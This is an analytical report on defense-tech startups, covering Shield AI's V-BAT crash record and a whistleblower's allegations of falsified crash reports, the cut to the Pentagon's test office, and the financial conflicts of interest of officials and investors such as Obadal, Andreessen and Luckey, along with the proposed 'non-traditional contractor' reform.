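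In July 2025, during a test of software for avoiding other aircraft, a V-BAT failed to detect a Cessna carrying two employees and the young son of one of them. The employees had to steer out of the drone's way. Tests like this are meant to find such software faults. Taking a child along was a lapse in judgment unrelated to rapid development.

Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges in a whistleblower complaint to the Labor Department that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its internal crash reports. He alleges that the company then used the altered record to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. Miller also says that employees told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying itself when a person was piloting it.

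In a separate lawsuit in federal court in Texas, Miller alleges sexual harassment by a senior director and says that Shield AI removed him from its Mishap Review Board after he complained about safety (Claims Journal (2026)). He also claims that the Cessna's evasive maneuver injured the child and that the company later promoted the pilot. Shield AI says that Miller's claims "lack merit" and that it will defend itself vigorously. These are one former employee's allegations, though other people told Reuters about the near-collision and said that at least three employees who raised safety concerns had been fired or had left.

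The companies defend failures by saying that engineers learn from them and customers get a better product. That defense depends on honest records of what failed, so the charge about the reports, if true, damages their case more than the crashes do.

### How often the V-BAT crashes

Shield AI did not comment on the crashes in its own fleet. It said that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since it upgraded the V-BAT in early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

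Dividing 50 crashes by 18,000 hours gives about 2.8 crashes per 1,000 hours, or one every 360 hours. But the crashes happened in the company's fleet over 18 months, while the hours go back to 2019 and may include everyone who has flown the drone. If the 18,000 hours include the company's test flights, its fleet must have flown fewer hours than that in those 18 months, so its crash rate was at least 2.8. If it flew 6,000 hours, for instance, the rate would be 8.3. If the total covers only customers' flights, it can't be used to calculate the fleet's crash rate.

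The real number of test hours is probably well below 18,000. Rosenberg (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, reports that prototypes of the upgraded model had flown nearly 2,000 hours when Shield AI introduced it in 2025.

A proper comparison would need the hours that the company's fleet flew in those 18 months and the hours that customers have flown since early 2025. It would also need Shield AI's definition of an operational mishap, because 10 mishaps could mean 10 destroyed aircraft or something milder. Testing and training would have to be counted separately, since a company may choose to risk a drone in a difficult test, while a training flight is close to what a customer does every day. Without these figures, neither Shield AI's 10 mishaps nor the 50 crashes show how reliable the V-BAT is in customers' hands. Still, a quarter of the fleet in a year and a half is a lot to lose for a drone that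 the company was already selling abroad.

Shield AI (2026) said in a company interview published on June 29 that the V-BAT was flying in Ukraine despite jamming, and that the US Coast Guard had credited it with helping to intercept $5 billion worth of drugs in the previous year.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, while these problems were accumulating, Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon office best placed to report on them independently, by about half. He left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that a review had found duplicated work and tasks that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut did not end operational testing, because the armed services' own test agencies run the trials that DOT&E oversees.

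Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programs, leaving troops with flawed weapons. The studies of delays also give little reason to expect a smaller office to speed up deliveries.

The Anduril cases give some support to both sides. People in the services wrote the Air Force summary, the sailors' report and the Army memo, so the services can identify a bad product without DOT&E. But the public learned of all three documents from journalists. DOT&E reports to Congress every year and does not run the programs it evaluates, whereas a service that has chosen a weapon has a reason to be lenient with it. The cut to DOT&E did not cause the failures described here, but it is more likely to reduce what Congress hears about later ones.

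### What the buyers did next

Most buyers continued with their purchases. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, under a contract for "testing, training and supportability". This shows that officials did not wait for the demonstration's result before ordering, though it does not prove that they ignored the crashes, since they must have prepared the order earlier. Romania kept its $30 million V-BAT agreement after the injury. In April 2026, two months after Shield AI paused flights, the US Navy chose the V-BAT to compete for $800 million of surveillance work, according to Shield AI (2026).

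The Navy is also paying for Shield AI's next aircraft, the X-BAT, a jet drone that takes off vertically and is meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. In October 2026 the Navy added $150 million to an existing agreement, which brought government and company spending on the aircraft to $400 million, according to Shield AI (2026). The company finished its first full-scale prototype by early November and plans to open a factory near Seattle in spring 2027 (Cook, 2026, *First X-BAT fighter jet prototype unveiled*). It expects a first flight within months (Williams, 2026, *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*). Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, called the schedule for getting the X-BAT into service "extremely ambitious".

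Shield AI told the Indian government in 2025 that the X-BAT would use the same flight controls as the V-BAT. Shield AI has not published the causes of the V-BAT crashes, so nobody outside the company knows whether those controls contributed. When Jeans asked whether the shared controls worried the Pentagon, a spokesperson answered that the department's mandate was to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale". The X-BAT should cost about $30 million, as much as 30 V-BATs, so the Pentagon could not afford to lose many of them.

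## Whether the advocates' financial stakes distort their advice

Anduril, Shield AI and their investors would make a great deal of money if the Pentagon took their advice. That does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to check it, and to ask whether the officials who act on it also have money at stake.

### What they stand to gain

Investors value Anduril and Shield AI on sales the companies have yet to make. In May 2026, Thrive Capital and a16z led a $5 billion funding round that valued Anduril at $61 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). By October, when Anduril let employees sell some of their shares, its valuation was about $90 billion. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion, about one forty-first of that valuation. Shield AI raised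 $1.5 billion in March at a valuation of $12.7 billion, more than double its previous one. Fortune (2026) reported that Shield AI expected at least $540 million in revenue in 2026.

The government does not yet spend nearly enough to justify these prices. Federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to national-security companies backed by venture capital and private equity in fiscal 2025, up 22 percent, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) reports that the 100 leading companies of this kind received only 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract money. Shifting another half a percent to them would double their Pentagon business.

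a16z has invested in 15 of those 100 companies. Besides Anduril it owns shares in Shield AI, the drone maker Skydio and Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. Its current American Dynamism fund holds just under $1.2 billion, according to Axios' *American Dynamism and its defense tech descend on D.C*.

### Michael Obadal and his Anduril stock

Federal law bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Contracts and decisions aimed at a few identifiable companies count as particular matters, but broad policy generally does not.

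Michael Obadal joined Anduril in 2023 after nearly 30 years in the Army. In 2025 President Trump nominated him as under secretary of the Army, the service's second-ranking civilian, who helps decide what weapons it buys. The Intercept's *Trump's Pick for a Top Army Job Works at a Weapons Company* revealed that Obadal owned Anduril stock worth $250,000 to $500,000 and planned to keep it. Anduril's valuation had risen from $8.5 billion to $28 billion while he worked there, and the company had just taken over the Army's $22 billion headset program.

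Obadal offered to give up his unvested Anduril stock and told senators he was "recused, writ large," from anything involving his former employer personally and substantially (Breaking Defense's *Army undersecretary nominee faces questions about financial ties to Anduril* (2025)). He could not sell the rest of his stock on an exchange because Anduril is privately held, but Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said private buyers trade its shares briskly. Don Fox, a former acting head of the Office of Government Ethics, thought recusal would satisfy the law but said Obadal would have to leave the room whenever Anduril, its products or its competitors came up.

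Even strict recusal would have left some broad decisions uncovered. Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that much of the Army's new modernization plan concerned drones and other things Anduril sells. A decision to buy drones instead of crewed aircraft could be worth more to Anduril than any single contract, yet an official might not have to recuse himself from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same point about the narrow meaning of "particular matter" in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). She asked its recipient to sell his Anduril stock and still avoid the company's contracts for four years. Lloyd Austin had accepted a four-year recusal from Raytheon's business when he became Secretary of Defense.

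In August Obadal agreed to give up all his Anduril equity. The law did not require this, and he seems to have agreed because of pressure from senators and the press. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47, and he took office on September 22 (Minadeo, 2025, *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*). He therefore never held the stock and the office at the same time, and no public evidence shows him steering a purchase toward Anduril.

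### Donald Trump Jr. and 1789 Capital

The president's son holds no government post, so the rule for officials does not apply to him. He is a partner in the venture firm 1789 Capital and reportedly has a multimillion-dollar stake in Unusual Machines, a drone company he advises.

Warren and two other Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about these interests in January 2026. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) lists more than $70 million in Pentagon contracts that companies in 1789's portfolio won between April and November 2025. Unusual Machines separately received $12.8 million. The largest sum was a $620 million loan from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital to Vulcan Elements, a small maker of rare-earth magnets for drones and radar. The loan was the office's largest to any company up to then and more than twice Vulcan's valuation, and it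 came only months after 1789 invested.

The evidence of influence is circumstantial. The senators cite press reports that Trump Jr. helped screen candidates for top Pentagon jobs after the 2024 election and looked for people who wanted to spend more on drones. He has also said that 1789 understands the administration's plans because "we helped craft some of that messaging". None of this shows he asked for the loan, and Vulcan and the Pentagon deny that he had any part in it. The Pentagon also has its own reasons to finance magnets that its weapons need. The senators asked whether other companies competed for the loan and whether Vulcan had the highest rating, and the answers would be better evidence than the timing.

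The senators' list of companies does not include Anduril or Shield AI. The case is more about access to the administration than about the startups' proposals. Recusal rules offer little protection when the person with the financial stake is a relative of the president rather than an official.

### Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey as advisers

In June 2026 Hegseth appointed Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy and on what forces to build. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* identifies a conflict of interest, because his firm owns shares in many of the companies that would benefit if the Pentagon bought more autonomous weapons.

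Andreessen must follow the same recusal rule as Obadal, but outsiders can't check whether he does, because board members with no other government job file confidential financial disclosures. The rule seems more likely to require too few recusals than too many. The board deals mostly with broad questions, which the rule hardly covers, so Andreessen could argue for a large shift toward autonomous weapons without recusing himself from anything. The Next Web suggests, by contrast, that he might have to recuse himself so often that he would have little left to advise on.

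The Next Web found no sign that Andreessen had done anything improper, and the board can only advise. Defenders of such appointments say the Pentagon needs advice from people who understand drones and AI. That is a good reason to ask Andreessen for his views, though it does less to justify asking him in private.

Palmer Luckey's new role ties the conflict of interest more closely to his own company's products. He is directing Project Meridian, a Pentagon study, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, and they have 120 days to describe future wars, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Project Meridian*. McQue and Bowman (2026) point out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons could benefit both Luckey's Anduril and Musk's SpaceX. Days after Hegseth announced the study, Anduril announced a Navy shipyard contract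 worth up to $2.9 billion. Asked about Luckey's ties to the administration, Brian Schimpf told CNBC, "We win based on the merits." The appointment is very unlikely to have led to the contract, since a deal of that size takes far longer than a week to arrange. The greater concern is the study's effect on later purchases.

### The critics' wider argument

Some critics blame individual conflicts of interest less than the way venture capital works. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, made this argument in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*. He says startups have to design, build and sell weapons quickly because their investors want rapid returns. González expects some of those weapons to reach troops without enough testing and to harm soldiers and civilians, according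 to a summary by the research project Intimacies of Remote Warfare.

The amounts invested make the pressure plausible. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 11 times what federal agencies committed to the leading companies that year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same firms, but investors on this scale need government spending to rise steeply. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in the Bulletin that the Pentagon's new emphasis on speed, scale and risk serves the investors' business model. González added that many startups will fail, and that taxpayers will have paid for part of the boom.

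Critics say investors turn their needs into policy through lobbying and hiring. The Bulletin examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Their contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Bulletin chose the nine mainly for their awards from the Pentagon's AI office, so these totals don't measure what drone makers or a16z spend. The totals are also small compared with what the five largest prime contractors spend.

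Staff moves are easier to trace to the startups. Over ten years, 21 members of the congressional armed services committees and 10 senior aides went to work for military contractors or became their lobbyists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy. One of the aides is Christian Brose, who ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before he joined Anduril. Another, Chris Vieson, used to lobby for a16z and now lobbies for Saronic while serving on a commission that advises Congress on the future Navy, including its use of unmanned vessels.

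Companies hire such people partly because they know how the Pentagon buys, and having that knowledge is not corrupt. Brose also criticized the military's weapons in a book before much of the current boom. Vieson's position is harder to defend because he advises Congress on a market in which his client sells.

### The companies' replies

The startups' main defense is that they "want to spend their own money" on research, as a16z puts it. This does distinguish them from contractors on cost-plus terms, because if Anduril designs a bad drone and nobody buys it, its shareholders bear the loss.

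But private money also gives a company a strong reason to describe a product as ready before it is, because its investors get nothing back until somebody buys it. Some people can profit sooner. Anduril's October offer allowed current and former employees to sell up to $1.3 billion in shares at a price based largely on future orders, and anyone who sold keeps the money even if the weapons later perform poorly.

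Supporters of the startups can also say that the prime contractors have the same conflicts on a larger scale. The five largest receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money and spend far more on influence than the startups do. They profit from the old rules just as a16z would profit from new ones, so their defense of those rules is no more trustworthy. The two groups also overlap, since Lockheed Martin's venture arm has invested in 14 of the 100 leading startups, one fewer than a16z. The startups' conflicts still matter, but the Pentagon would hear from very few people who build weapons if it listened only to those with nothing to gain.

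Advocates with a financial stake can still be right. Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks ran from inside the Pentagon, supported the startups' complaint about slow approvals, and GAO, which has no such stake, shares Brandon Tseng's complaint about requirements. The advocates' motives matter little where such independent evidence exists, and more for proposals whose effects nobody has measured.

### Who would gain from a new definition of "non-traditional"

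The status of non-traditional defense contractor has been worth more since Congress passed the fiscal 2026 defense act. *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), written by two procurement lawyers for The Government Contractor, explains that companies with this status no longer have to certify their cost figures when they negotiate a price, follow the federal rules on which costs they may charge, or maintain accounting systems that meet the Pentagon's standards. Officials can reimpose these duties only with a written justification and notice to Congress.

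Non-traditional contractors can also bid directly for "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts outside most procurement rules. Established contractors must usually bring in a non-traditional partner or share the cost. The Pentagon signed 7,400 such agreements worth $18 billion in 2024. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon weapons buyer who encouraged their use in some cases, told the Bulletin that the agreements can hide sweetheart deals.

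The Senate's version of the 2026 act contained a test like the one a16z wants, based on whether the government repays a company's research and bidding costs. A company would have qualified as non-traditional if it charged less than $1.1 million of these costs a year to cost-reimbursement contracts, however much it sold to the Pentagon, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA would let large contractors keep ‘non-traditional’ status indefinitely* (2025). Negotiators removed the test from the final act, as reported in Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

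| Company | Current law | With the Senate's test added |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | Qualifies automatically | No change |
| Larger company with only commercial or competitively awarded fixed-price contracts | Qualifies | No change |
| Larger company with mostly fixed-price work and one contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards | Loses status until a year after that work ends | Qualifies if it stays below $1.1 million |
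| Prime contractor that charges much of its research to cost-reimbursement contracts | Does not qualify | No change |

a16z argues on behalf of small startups, but they would gain almost nothing at first because small businesses are already exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards. A startup would benefit later if it outgrew that exemption and then won a contract that brought it under the full standards. Congress has already made this less likely by raising the contract size at which the standards apply from $2.5 million to $35 million. The immediate benefit would go to larger companies that sell mainly at fixed prices but have, or want, some contracts under the full standards.

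Anduril fits that description. It would probably qualify under the Senate's test if it kept the research and bidding costs it charged to cost-reimbursement contracts below the limit. This is an inference from how the company does business, since Washington Technology named no firms and Anduril does not publish its accounts. Anduril may already qualify under current law, which has no limit on size or revenue and applies to each legal entity separately. A corporate group can therefore keep the status in one subsidiary while another performs the contract that would forfeit it.

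The Senate's test would also have missed some of the taxpayer money that a16z says auditors should track. It counted research that a company starts on its own and later charges to the government as overhead, but not prototypes that the Pentagon pays for directly under a contract. A company could therefore have developed several weapons largely at public expense and still passed.

There is a good argument for sparing even large companies from prices based on audited costs. Under a fixed price, a manufacturer that finds a cheaper way to build a missile keeps the savings, so it has more reason to look for one. Fixed prices work well as long as a rival can underbid the manufacturer. Once the Pentagon depends on one supplier, officials need some other way to tell whether the price is fair, and knowing who paid for the original research does not help them.

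Congress could address this by limiting the status to companies below a certain level of defense sales, or by requiring cost data for large orders placed without competition. a16z's published proposal includes neither. Without either, the change would do more for a $90 billion company in its portfolio than for a startup trying to win its first contract. By contrast, the past-performance reform, which a16z also supported, mainly helps newcomers, including some that will compete with Anduril.
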